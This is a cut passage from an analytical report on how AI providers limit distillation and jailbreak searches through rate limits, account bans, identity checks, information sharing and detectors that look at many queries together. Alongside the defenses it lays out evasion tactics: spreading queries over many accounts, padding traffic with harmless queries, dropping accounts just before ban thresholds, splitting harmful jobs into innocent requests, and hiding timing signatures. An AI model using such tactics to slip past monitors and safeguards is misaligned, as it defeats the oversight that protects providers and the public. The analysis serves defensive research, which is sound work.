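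A direct test would train the same student with and without the stolen answers, but outsiders don't have the data to run one. The Chinese companies' next models may offer some evidence. In October, Anthropic reported early signs that its new defenses had cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. If distillation is the core of the companies' work, those models should improve noticeably more slowly. If they don't, distillation may still have been important, because 1% of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still be 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples used to train R1's students.

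On current evidence, distillation probably gives these companies a faster and cheaper way to add skills such as agentic coding to models they have already trained. It does not replace the trillions of tokens needed to build those models, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much of the final product comes from distillation.

### Which copies a cap would hinder

Suppose a provider could cap the total number of queries a distiller makes across all its accounts. The table compares three such caps with the attacks described above.

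| Cap on total queries | What an attacker could still do | What the cap would hinder |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands | copy a very simple model exactly; teach a capable student one narrow skill with carefully chosen questions | collecting and filtering 59,000 answers, as the s1 team did |
| Hundreds of thousands | repeat the s1 project; run a campaign as large as DeepSeek's first | collecting 800,000 reasoning examples; copying many agentic skills at once |
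| Millions | collect 800,000 reasoning examples; run a campaign as large as Zhipu's | campaigns as large as Alibaba's; recovering a last layer; training a student from nothing |

A cap in the thousands would do the most to prevent distillation, but many legitimate customers need more than that. A Start account allows about 11,400 queries a month, so collecting 800,000 examples would take almost six years, and the teacher model would be long out of date by then.

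Larger customers have much higher limits. A Scale account could collect 800,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each in about 17 hours. Reasoning traces are often longer. At 10,000 tokens each, 800,000 traces would exceed the account's monthly spending cap of $200,000, so collecting them would take until the second month. That delay would do little to discourage a company that spends months developing each model.

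A cap in the millions of queries would not affect most legitimate customers, but it would force a large distiller to choose which skills to copy. It would barely constrain someone who wanted to copy only one.

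## Splitting queries across accounts and providers

Providers apply most of their limits to each account separately, so an attacker with many accounts can finish much sooner. If an attack needs *N* queries and the attacker has *A* accounts that can each send *r* queries a day, the number of days it takes is

$$T=\frac{N}{A\times r}$$

The automated search that got past Anthropic's classifiers needed about 660,000 queries. With a limit of 100 queries a day per account, one account would need 18 years to run that search, while 1,000 accounts could finish in under a week. If the provider cut the limit to ten queries a day, the attacker could keep the same pace with 10,000 accounts.

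The formula assumes that the attacker can send queries in parallel. This is possible in best-of-N sampling and most distillation, where no query depends on the answer to another, but in a guided search, some queries have to wait for earlier answers. If each of the 660,000 queries had to wait for the one before it and took two seconds, the search would last at least 15 days. At 100 queries a day per account, the attacker would then gain nothing from having more than 432 accounts.

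If the provider also bans each account after *B* queries, the attack uses up *N*/*B* accounts in total, however many run at once. With *B* = 100, the search would use up 6,600 accounts. An attacker who started with none and could get 100 a day would need 66 days. When bans come this quickly, the supply of new accounts matters more than the rate limit.

### How many accounts the known campaigns used

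In February 2026, Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts behind 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 per account. The distillers used proxy resellers, which sell access to a model through accounts they control. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

Anthropic's September threat report gives enough detail to calculate daily averages for four later operations. The Zhipu figure is based on the assumption that all the exchanges in that row came from the 273 accounts Anthropic identified.

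| Operation | Accounts | Exchanges | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | 1 | about 850 |
| Zhipu, cleaning reasoning traces | 273 | 770,609 | 10 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi, replaying its users' sessions | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | 20 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarding customers' requests | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 10 | under 6 |

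With a limit of 100 queries a day per account, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts to keep up its peak rate. The limit would not have slowed Xiaomi or Moonshot if they spread their queries evenly, because their accounts sent no more queries on average than a light user might. These averages cover only the traffic that Anthropic attributed to each company. An account in a reseller's network may have served other customers too, so its total use could have been much higher.

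Bans interrupted these operations but didn't end them. Alibaba had two main pools of accounts, the first with nearly 5,000. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the existing accounts in the second.

A smaller operator took longer to recover after Anthropic banned the accounts behind its platform in May 2026. The platform gave life scientists in unsupported countries access to Claude. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. Resellers may recover faster. Qian (2026) writes in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that suppliers can set up a new proxy within hours of a ban.

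### What a fake account costs

Many websites ask new users to enter a code sent to their phone, which makes fake accounts more expensive. More than a decade ago, *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* drew on Google's data to measure the effect. At the time, sellers charged $5 per thousand unverified accounts at the email service Mail.ru and $8 per thousand at Yahoo. According to slides on the study, phone-verified accounts cost 10 to 100 times as much. Seven merchants sold verified Google accounts for $85 to $500 per thousand and delivered them in 24 to 48 hours, and all of the accounts worked.

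The price fell by 30% to 40% over the ten months of the study as sellers took advantage of free internet phone numbers, and the fall lasted until Google started to penalize suspect verifications. A check adds only as much to the price of an account as the cheapest way to pass it costs, so a provider has to keep closing off the cheap ways.

Current prices come from an index that tracks what sellers charge to pass the phone check on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. Its creators describe it in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for the year to July 2025:

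| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. But Japan's strict rules help a website only if the attacker needs a Japanese number. A fake Facebook account registered in one country can post about another, so buyers can choose the cheapest country. WhatsApp and Telegram show users' phone numbers, so influence campaigns need local ones, and account prices on the two platforms rose by 15% and 12% on average before national elections. If a model provider accepts customers from many countries, attackers can likewise use numbers from the cheapest one and will pay roughly the price there, unless the provider treats numbers from some countries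 with more suspicion.

The listed price can also understate the cost of a working verification. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one big seller's verifications worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. At 26 cents a try, a working verification from the first seller would cost about $1.24 if buyers also pay for failures. The researchers attributed much of the difference to virtual phone numbers, which many platforms now block. Numbers from physical SIM cards are much harder to distinguish from those of ordinary customers.

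An account with a model provider usually costs more than this because the provider asks for more than a phone number. Anthropic also requires a credit card from a supported country and a matching billing address, according to Qian. Separate merchants supply the accounts, phone numbers and means of payment, and almost nobody runs the whole chain. When a provider bans one reseller's accounts, another reseller can use the same suppliers and sell to the same customers.

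### Why resold access can be cheaper than the official price

Someone who buys from a reseller doesn't have to collect accounts and may pay less per query than an honest customer. Qian found that resellers in China typically charge 70% to 90% less than Anthropic. At a 90% discount, the 4.4-cent query from the earlier examples would cost 0.44 cents.

Resellers can charge so little because they don't pay full price. Some collect free trial credits or divide one flat-rate subscription among several customers. Others use stolen credit cards, according to Willison. Qian also reports claims by Chinese developers that resellers earn their real profit by selling records of customers' conversations, though nobody has verified how common this is.

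Some of the access is stolen. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) describes a software architect whose bill included $25,000 of usage he had not authorized, and an organization that lost nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud. Okta sells login security, so it has an interest in the problem, but Anthropic also reports that resellers use stolen credentials. In these cases, the victim pays for the attacker's queries, so a higher price per query mostly hurts the victim.

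Customers who buy discounted access may get a worse model, because they can't easily check which model answers them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. Fifteen were run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves, and four of the 17 have since closed. The researchers tested 24 model offerings from three of the most popular services by comparing their answers with those of known models. Eleven failed the identity test, and three more differed substantially from the official model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of medical exam questions correctly when accessed directly, but the resellers' versions answered only about 37% correctly.

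Resellers that substitute a different model for the one advertised can hurt both kinds of attacker. A distiller who pays for answers from a leading model may be training on answers from a weak one, and someone searching for a jailbreak may find one that works only on the substitute. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that harmfulness scores through resellers ranged from well below the official model's to nearly twice as high, so a reseller's customer could badly misjudge how well an attack works. The study did not test Claude, and it covered too few services to show how common substitution is.

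A company that can afford it may avoid unreliable access by running its own network. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect other people's exchanges with those models. Individuals have less choice, so the attackers with the smallest budgets are left with the cheapest access, which is also the least reliable.

### What identity checks add

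In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users must present the physical document, and scans and digital IDs are rejected. Someone who verifies on behalf of an organization must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic may ask for verification when a customer tries to use certain capabilities or during a routine check. It also requires verification when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and bans the account if the customer fails verification.

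These checks probably add far more to the price of an account than phone verification does. The closest comparison in Qian's article is a black market in identities for Worldcoin, a project that verifies people by scanning their irises. Sellers there charged under $30 for scans collected from people in Cambodia and Kenya. At $30 each, identities for 24,000 accounts would cost $720,000, compared with $2,400 for phone verifications at the UK price. A large AI company could pay either sum, but few individuals could pay $720,000.

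According to Qian, some attackers get around photo checks by using AI to imitate a person, and others recruit real people in poorer countries to pass the checks for them. Her account of the recruiters is based on informal conversations and desk research, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. If she is right, the checks also create a market for the identities of people who may not understand what they are selling.

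An identity check that applies only to suspicious accounts adds less to an attacker's costs than the price of passing it. When Anthropic asks for an ID, the attacker can pass the check or open another account, and will choose whichever is cheaper. If a new account costs a dollar, the request costs the attacker about a dollar, the same as a ban. Identity checks are therefore effective only if unverified accounts have low limits. Google's waiting periods and Anthropic's Evaluation tier can already hold new customers to low limits.

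Trusting verified customers too much can make attacks cheaper. Suppose an unverified account costs 50 cents and a verified one costs $30.50. The verified account is the better buy if the attacker can make more than 61 times as many queries with it before the provider closes it. A provider that gives verified customers a hundred times the allowance and watches them no more closely would lower the attacker's cost per query.

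An ID check also does not stop someone who takes over an account after its owner has passed the check. A stolen account comes with its owner's payment history and limits. In one case in the September threat report, criminals used a company's stolen API key for about three weeks, both to attack other organizations and for their own projects.

The view that attackers get around limits by replacing accounts fits large distillers, which had thousands of accounts, spares in reserve and enough money to replace them. It fits less well for someone with a small budget whose attack triggers many flags. If the provider closed each account after 100 queries, the 660,000-query search would need 6,600 accounts, and verifying them by phone would cost $660 at the UK price. That is twice the $330 that the UK AI Security Institute reported for the search itself, which used far cheaper queries than the 4.4-cent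 example. Buying a $30 identity for each account would cost $198,000.

Such an attacker also has to keep thousands of accounts from looking related, which is difficult when they come from a few suppliers. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, and Anthropic traced logins for one reseller to a group of accounts it had already banned. Buying from a reseller avoids the work of collecting accounts, but the reseller has a reason to turn away a customer whose queries are constantly flagged, because it could lose accounts that its other customers use.

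### Moving to another seller or another model

An attacker can reach the same model through several sellers. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the Chinese companies used the model developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, aggregators that offer many models through one interface, and proxy resellers. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When one route was blocked, their systems automatically switched to another. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the companies chose among routes partly by price.

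If sellers don't compare records, their limits add up. An attacker with *A*₁ accounts at one seller and *A*₂ at another can send *A*₁*r*₁ + *A*₂*r*₂ queries a day to the same model. If a developer lowers its own limits, attackers may therefore just move to a cloud platform that sells the same model with higher limits.

Switching models is harder for someone in the middle of a jailbreak search than for a distiller, because progress against Claude may be useless against Gemini, while a distiller can combine answers from several models. According to the three agencies, Moonshot collected outputs from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

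Whether an attacker switches depends on how much they lose by using the next-best model. Let *V*₁ be the value of success with the protected model and *C*₁ its cost, and let *V*₂ and *C*₂ be the same for the alternative. The attacker will stay with the protected model only if

$$C_1 < V_1-V_2+C_2$$

A hypothetical attacker values success at $1,000 with the best model and $700 with an open-weight model that costs $20 to run. The attacker will switch to the open model once the best model costs more than $320. Tightening the limit on the best model beyond that point has no effect on this attacker, who still gets something worth $700. If the open model were just as good, the attacker would switch once the best model cost more than $20.

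The biological research cases in Anthropic's September report show such switching. The platform for life scientists sent a competitor's model requests that Claude would refuse. A researcher working on bird flu used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, two weaker models that lacked the strictest biology safeguards. Anthropic concluded that its safeguards had pushed this researcher toward models that could offer much less help. Zhipu similarly gave up on copying Fable 5's cybersecurity skills and turned to less protected models.

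Safeguards are still useful despite these moves. If a dangerous project needs the best model's abilities, forcing the attacker to use a weaker model may be enough to make the project fail. Limits are more effective when the alternatives are weaker, so how well one provider's safeguards work depends heavily on what other providers release.

Demand for resold Claude suggests that open models cannot yet fully replace it for ordinary work. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* reports that Claude is especially popular with Chinese programmers, even though DeepSeek and Z.ai (Zhipu's name outside China) offer some of the most capable open models. But people who want harmful answers may find open models good enough, since they can remove the safeguards.

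### What companies gain by sharing information

A single provider may see too little of an operation to recognize it. In April 2026, Anthropic found a Chinese app studio running a network of fake dating profiles. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages over two weeks, a second company's model suggested replies for paid workers, and another model made profile pictures. None of Claude's conversations revealed that the users were being deceived about whom they were talking to or how the studio made its money. Anthropic shared its findings with the other companies. This was fraud, but a distiller or jailbreaker can divide work among providers in the same way.

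Sharing can also make each fake identity less valuable. Suppose a buyer can use one identity at five providers and make 1,000 queries at each before being banned. If the first ban led the other four providers to close their accounts too, the buyer could get little more than 1,000 queries for the same price, though the total would be higher if the other accounts were already in use. The phone verification market depends on such reuse. The University of Cambridge researchers explain that sellers use one SIM card for hundreds of platforms and recover its cost across many sales. If platforms reported abused numbers to each other, each card would bring in fewer sales, and sellers would probably have to charge more for each one.

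Anthropic said in February that it was already sharing technical signs of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and that partners had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. In April, the White House warned in a memo that distillers were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. The government planned to share intelligence with US companies, according to NewKerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026).

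The September advisory recommends wider sharing, but SecureWorld points out that rival AI companies have no established way to do this. It adds that the agencies did not specify who should organize the sharing or what legal protection participants would get. Each company would give competitors information about its customers. Companies would also spread each other's mistakes, so a business that one provider wrongly accused of distillation could lose access to every leading model at once.

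Speed is another problem, because a reseller that can replace its accounts within hours will often have new ones before companies finish sharing information about the old ones. Information about the organization behind the accounts stays useful longer than a list of banned accounts. Anthropic says it now tries to trace suspicious accounts to a specific organization so that it can act against all of them together.

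Companies also can't share records they don't have. Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't store their conversations. The life-science platform used such a service to hide its users' questions, and those users kept reaching Claude through partners with these agreements even after Anthropic banned the operator's accounts. Requests through a reseller leave records, but these identify the reseller's accounts, not the person who wrote the prompt. To find that person, a provider would need the reseller's help or enough similar queries to recognize one customer's work among many.

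## Detecting an attack from many queries together

Researchers first built detectors that judge many queries together for image classifiers, which faced attacks similar to today's. Some attackers sent a classifier thousands of images to copy it. Others searched for an adversarial example, an image with changes that people barely notice but that make the classifier give the wrong label.

### Similarity detectors for image classifiers

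*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector for model copying. The detector stores a selection of each customer's past images and measures how far each new image is from the nearest stored one with the same label. An ordinary customer's distances roughly follow a bell curve. Copying attacks of the time used synthetic images at controlled distances, which produced spikes in the distribution. Once the detector has more than 100 distances, it computes a statistic that is close to 1 when they fit a bell curve, and raises an alarm if the statistic falls below a threshold.

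On a model that reads handwritten digits, PRADA caught one attack after 120 queries and another after 5,560, with no false alarms. Attacks on a road-sign model were harder to distinguish from normal use, because a car approaching a sign may photograph it 30 times, and these near-identical pictures distort the bell curve much as an attack does. The threshold that caught every attack on this model also raised many false alarms on such sequences.

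An attacker who knew how PRADA worked could hide by adding useless queries, but would need at least three to ten extra queries for each useful one. So even a detector that attackers can evade may shrink their effective query budget. However, *D-ADD* (2025) points out that PRADA barely reacts when an attacker copies a model using natural images. Someone who distills a language model with ordinary prompts has the same advantage.

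*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector for adversarial searches, which send many slightly different versions of one image. The detector converts each image into a short list of numbers, similar for similar-looking images, and stores the lists for each account. It then averages the distance from each new image to its nearest stored neighbors and raises an alarm if the average is too small. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger it. They assumed that the provider would close the account after an alarm, so they judged the detector by how many accounts an attacker would lose before succeeding. They also suggested waiting for a random number of queries before each ban, so that the attacker could not tell which query had triggered the alarm.

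An attacker with many accounts can still make progress between bans. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares each new image with recent images from all users. It stores a fingerprint of each image, made of short codes from which nobody can reconstruct the picture. Small edits leave most of the codes unchanged, so the detector can recognize related images by counting matches. It recognized most attacks after two to six queries, although the attacks needed thousands to succeed. When it rejected every query it recognized, no attack succeeded. Persistent attackers succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against Chen and colleagues' detector, which clears its history after each alarm.

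Attackers who adapted to similarity detectors later got past them, as *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) recounts.

### Flags as the attacker's real cost

For years, researchers who designed attacks on image classifiers competed to use as few queries as possible. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argued that they were counting the wrong thing. A website that filters out forbidden images pays little attention to ordinary uploads, but may restrict or close an account whose uploads it flags. They proposed measuring the cost of an attack as

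$$\text{cost}=Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where *c*₀ is the cost of any query and *c* with the subscript "flagged" is the further cost of a flag. In the existing attacks they tested, the classifier flagged between 50% and 84% of the queries.

One paper used social media companies' rules to estimate how much more a flagged query costs an attacker than an ordinary one. Facebook restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let users put 1,000 photos in a single album. On this basis, the paper estimated that a flagged query costs perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

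Debenedetti and colleagues then redesigned an attack to draw fewer flags and tried both versions on a commercial filter for sexual images:

| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Accounts needed at seven flags each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing version | 225 | 172 | 25 |
| Redesigned version | 311 | 79 | 12 |

The redesigned attack sends 86 more queries and draws 93 fewer flags, so it is more efficient whenever a flag hurts the attacker more than about one ordinary query does. A provider that counted only queries would judge it less efficient than the other attack.

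Avoiding flags can also be very inefficient. Another of their redesigned attacks reduced flags by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 but sent at least 350 times as many queries. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that such attacks can make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, which is also expensive. An attacker who sends more queries to avoid flags reaches the rate limit sooner, so rate limits and flag counts reinforce each other. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that the reduction in flags would probably not be enough anyway, since even a few hundred would alert a defender.

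Safeguard classifiers on language models put attackers in much the same position. If Anthropic's classifiers had flagged half of the 660,000 queries in the automated search by Davies and colleagues, and Anthropic had closed each account at its fifth flag, each account would have lasted about ten queries and the search would have needed about 66,000 accounts.

### False flags on honest accounts

Classifiers make mistakes, so a provider can't reasonably ban an account at its first flag. Suppose the false-positive rate is 0.1% and an honest customer sends 1,000 queries a month. The customer can expect one false flag. If each false flag is independent of the others, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events. The chance of five or more in a month is then

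$$1-e^{-1}\left(1+1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{6}+\frac{1}{24}\right)\approx 0.0037$$

or about 0.4%. An attacker whose queries draw a flag half the time reaches five flags after ten queries on average.

Closing accounts at five flags would still shut out about 3,700 of every million such customers each month. Raising the limit to ten flags seems to solve the problem, because an honest customer has about a one in nine million chance of reaching it and the attacker gains only ten more queries per account.

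False flags tend to cluster. A program may resend a blocked query and draw another flag each time. A virologist or a security engineer may draw flags every day because classifiers often mistake their subjects for misuse, while most people never draw one. Image detectors had the same trouble with the road signs, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera.

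In the table below, the average false-positive rate is always 0.1% and every customer sends 1,000 queries a month. Only the distribution of the false flags changes.

| How false flags occur | Honest customers with five or more | Honest customers with ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.4% | 0.00001% |
| In batches of five, when a program resends a blocked query | 18% | 1.8% |
| All on 1% of customers, at a tenth of their queries | 1% | 1% |

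A provider can deal with the batches by counting identical queries as one flag. The specialists in the last row are a harder problem. Each collects about 100 flags a month, so raising the limit to ten doesn't spare any of them.

The provider could look at the share of an account's queries that it flags, which is 10% for these specialists and 50% for the attacker. But an attacker can lower their share by adding harmless queries. If the provider acts on any account above 1%, the attacker needs about 50 harmless queries for each attack query. If it raises the limit to 10% to spare the specialists, the attacker needs only about four. The provider could avoid this by verifying specialists and giving only them the higher limit, provided that attackers can't pose as specialists.

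An attacker could also abandon each account just before it reaches the limit. With a limit of five flags, the search by Davies and colleagues would then leave behind about 82,500 accounts, each with four flags from roughly eight queries. Among a million honest customers with independent false flags, about 15,000 would have exactly four in a month, but they would typically have sent around a thousand queries each. The abandoned accounts would therefore be easy to notice as a group, even though none of them had reached the limit.

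### Attacks that raise few flags

This kind of counting mostly misses distillation, because classifiers rarely flag distillation queries. *DistillGuard* (2026) calls a distillation query "indistinguishable from a legitimate one". Defenses that look for suspicious patterns within one user's session fail against a distiller with many accounts, as *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) notes.

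*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares a batch of queries with past honest traffic. The batch can come from one account, a group of accounts or the entire API. The detector tests for a change in the mix of queries, so nobody has to decide whether any single query is malicious.

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, independent researcher Khilar (2026) tested how much a provider can learn from queries alone. Khilar took real chatbot conversations, treated each internet address as an account, and added a simulated extraction campaign. The campaign's 50 accounts together sent about 1,640 queries a week, and none was busier than an ordinary user. A monitor summarized the topics each account asked about, then searched for groups of accounts whose topics differed from normal traffic in the same way.

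Monitors that judged each account separately caught the campaign in at most 1% of weeks. In 17 weeks of data that Khilar had set aside for a final test, the group monitors caught 86% to 100% of campaigns that used questions from mathematics or programming datasets, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. When the distiller mixed in ordinary prompts, the best monitor still caught 50% to 96% of campaigns.

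No monitor caught a campaign that used real users' prompts and drew more of them from useful topics. But the campaigns that escaped every monitor improved a small student model's mathematics by at most 42% as much as the easily detected ones did. Monitoring can therefore protect a model a little even when it catches nobody, by pushing distillers toward queries that teach the student less.

A real provider's detection rates would probably be much lower. The 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test, while a large provider might be looking for 50 among hundreds of thousands. When the campaign's share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that caught it reliably without too many false alarms.

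Honest groups set a limit that better software can't remove. Suppose an honest group that behaves exactly like a distillation campaign appears in a share π of weeks, and the provider will accept false alarms in at most a share α of weeks. A monitor that catches the campaign with probability *P* must also react to the honest group with probability *P*. Therefore π*P* can't exceed α, which means

$$P\le\frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

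If such a group appears in one week out of five and false alarms are tolerated in 1% of weeks, the provider can catch the campaign at most 5% of the time. Such groups exist. When Khilar simulated honest users running a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts, one monitor reacted in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did to distillation. Campaigns that forward real customers' requests, as Moonshot's and DeepSeek's did, may be impossible to detect from the queries alone.

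The less a campaign differs from honest traffic, the longer it takes to detect. If *D* measures how much evidence a week of traffic provides, the best possible test needs about ln(1/α)/*D* weeks on average. With α at 1%, a campaign with *D* = 0.5 would run for about nine weeks before the provider could be confident. If the distiller halves *D* by making the traffic look more ordinary, this becomes about 18 weeks. Until then, only rate limits and prices restrict what the distiller collects.

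Splitting a harmful job into innocent-looking requests also reduces the number of flags. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* tests this with an attacker who has a weak model without safeguards and a strong model with them. The weak model can't answer the test questions and the strong one refuses them, so the attacker has to get the strong model's help without revealing the purpose. Splitting the questions helped attackers more than earlier methods did, and detectors that judged one prompt at a time had trouble detecting it. Detectors that kept a history of each user's queries were more promising.

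### Signs that link accounts

The accounts behind a campaign may reveal it even when the queries look ordinary. Anthropic saw synchronized traffic and identical patterns across DeepSeek's accounts, in addition to the shared payment methods. It attributed the campaigns partly through IP addresses and request metadata, the technical details that accompany a query. Moonshot's metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched the company's published product plans. Moonshot had used several types of account, which made it harder to see that the accounts were connected.

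Nearly every sign that Anthropic or the NSA, CISA and FBI name has a possible innocent explanation too:

| Sign | Named by | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many prompts with the same structure | Anthropic | a company using one template for all its customers |
| Shared payment method | Anthropic | one business with several accounts |
| Synchronized traffic | Anthropic | a company dividing a large job among its accounts |
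| New account at maximum use immediately | US agencies | a finished app moving from another provider |
| Heavy use of a cheap subscription | US agencies | an enthusiastic programmer |
| Traffic on the scale of a large company | US agencies | a small company with a popular product |

Combining signs helps less than it would if the signs were independent. Three independent signs that each appeared on 1% of honest accounts would all appear on only one honest account in a million. But a business that divides a large job among its own accounts is likely to show the first three signs in the table at once. The same clustering made the calculation with false flags unreliable.

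Timing can reveal a connection without any reference to what the queries ask. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, starts from the fact that a campaign's software usually waits for one answer before sending the next query. Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts and are always waiting for an answer. The accounts take turns, but exactly eight are busy at any moment. With 40 unrelated customers who are each busy a fifth of the time, the average is also eight, but the number goes up and down by chance. Khilar compares the two with the ratio

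$$R=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(\sum_i X_i\right)}{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(X_i)}$$

where *X* with the subscript *i* is the number of queries that account *i* has in progress, and Var is the variance, a measure of how much a number fluctuates. For the unrelated customers the variances simply add up, so *R* is 1. For the campaign in this example the total never changes, so *R* is 0.

The method works best when the provider already knows some of the campaign's accounts. Given a fifth of them, Khilar ranked other accounts by how closely their timing matched that of the known ones. Within 20 minutes, a campaign account outranked an unrelated one 92% to 100% of the time for several types of software, including in tests among more than 1,600 real accounts. A search for hidden campaigns in the same real traffic failed when it started without any known accounts.

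Query monitors and timing therefore complement each other. One of Khilar's query monitors flagged only 12% to 31% of a campaign's accounts, but 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to attackers. A defender could start from those accounts and use timing to find the rest. The attacker might then lose most of a pool of accounts at once, rather than one at a time as expected.

Khilar points out that timing can show that accounts share machinery but not why they share it, so it can't distinguish a distiller from an honest company that spreads its work over several accounts. An attacker can also set up a campaign to leave no such trace. In Khilar's tests, this didn't slow the campaign under generous rate limits, but it reduced the campaign's speed by 39% to 45% when limits were tight and the attacker could run few queries at once. A rate limit that attackers can get around with more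 accounts may still be worthwhile because it makes those accounts harder to hide.

### How quickly providers ban distillers

许 reports that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation by October 2026. Khilar quotes Anthropic as saying that it often banned accounts less than two hours after they joined a campaign. Khilar's query monitors would need weeks to detect a well-disguised campaign, so Anthropic probably relies on more than the mix of topics. The speed may also reflect easier cases, because Anthropic can time bans only for accounts it detected.

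How much a distiller can collect in two hours depends on the rate limit. A Start account running at full speed can use up its entire monthly allowance of about 11,400 queries in that time. At the average pace of Alibaba's accounts on their busiest day, an account would complete only about 70 exchanges, so a campaign of 151 million exchanges would need more than two million accounts. A distiller who expects quick bans has a strong incentive to use each new account as fast as possible, which is one of the signs the US agencies recommend watching for. Low limits on new accounts would keep this tactic from collecting much data before a ban.

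Anthropic also reported a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Khilar applies this figure to the classifiers used to ban accounts, while 许 applies it to those that block attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. If the rate applies to accounts, up to 1,000 in every million honest customers could wrongly lose access, whereas if it applies to queries, a customer who sends 1,000 queries can expect up to one to be wrongly blocked and may never face a ban.

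The number of bans is a poor measure of how much data Anthropic protected, since distillers replaced banned accounts within hours, as Just Security notes. The 90% to 99% drop in harvested data that Anthropic reported is a better measure, but bans may account for only a small part of that drop.

### The privacy cost of keeping histories

All of these methods require the provider to store information about its customers. Chen and colleagues warned that storing queries for longer than necessary creates privacy risks, which is one reason their detector keeps short lists of numbers instead of images. Li and colleagues went further by storing codes that nobody can turn back into images.

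Protecting privacy this way is harder with text. Blacklight's codes match when two images share most of their pixels, but two prompts can ask for the same thing in different words. To recognize a reworded request, the provider has to keep a record of what earlier prompts meant, and anyone who obtains that record learns something about what customers asked. Customers discuss illnesses, legal problems and unreleased products with these models, so a leak could do serious harm.

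Keeping a longer history of queries makes slower attacks detectable. Blacklight keeps its records for only a day or two before deleting them, which is long enough to catch a program that sends thousands of similar images in an hour. Khilar's query monitor compares each week with the previous four, so it needs five weeks of traffic, slightly more than the 30 days that Anthropic keeps Fable traffic by default. A provider could make the same comparison by keeping statistical summaries of the older weeks and deleting the queries themselves. Summaries would be less help against someone who spreads one dangerous project over several months, because the evidence is in the content of the queries.

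Zero-data-retention agreements, which some business customers have, rule out much of this. A provider can still run a classifier on each query as it arrives and block the answer. But it can't compare the query with last week's, or search for earlier victims and accomplices when it discovers a new kind of attack. Depending on the contract, it may be able to keep records that contain no text, such as the number of flags on an account. Khilar's timing method needs only the account's identity and the times when each query arrived and its answer ended.

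One compromise would be to store only the queries that a classifier flags. This would avoid storing most customers' queries and preserve much of the evidence of a jailbreak search. It would do little against distillation or a carefully divided project, because the individual queries look harmless and a classifier is unlikely to flag them.

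## What prices and bans add to an attacker's bill

A provider can make an attack more expensive by charging more for each query or by closing the attacker's accounts sooner. Suppose an attack takes *N* queries at a price *c* each. The provider flags a share *f* of them and bans an account after *k* flags, and a replacement account costs *a*. The attacker collects *Nf* flags and loses *Nf*/*k* accounts, so the bill is

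$$C = Nc+\frac{Nf}{k}\,a$$

This is the earlier cost formula with *k*/*f* as the number of queries an account makes before a ban. Each query costs *c* for the answer and *fa*/*k* for the accounts, so bans add more to the attacker's bill than the query price does when *fa*/*k* is larger than *c*.

### A jailbreak search and a distillation campaign

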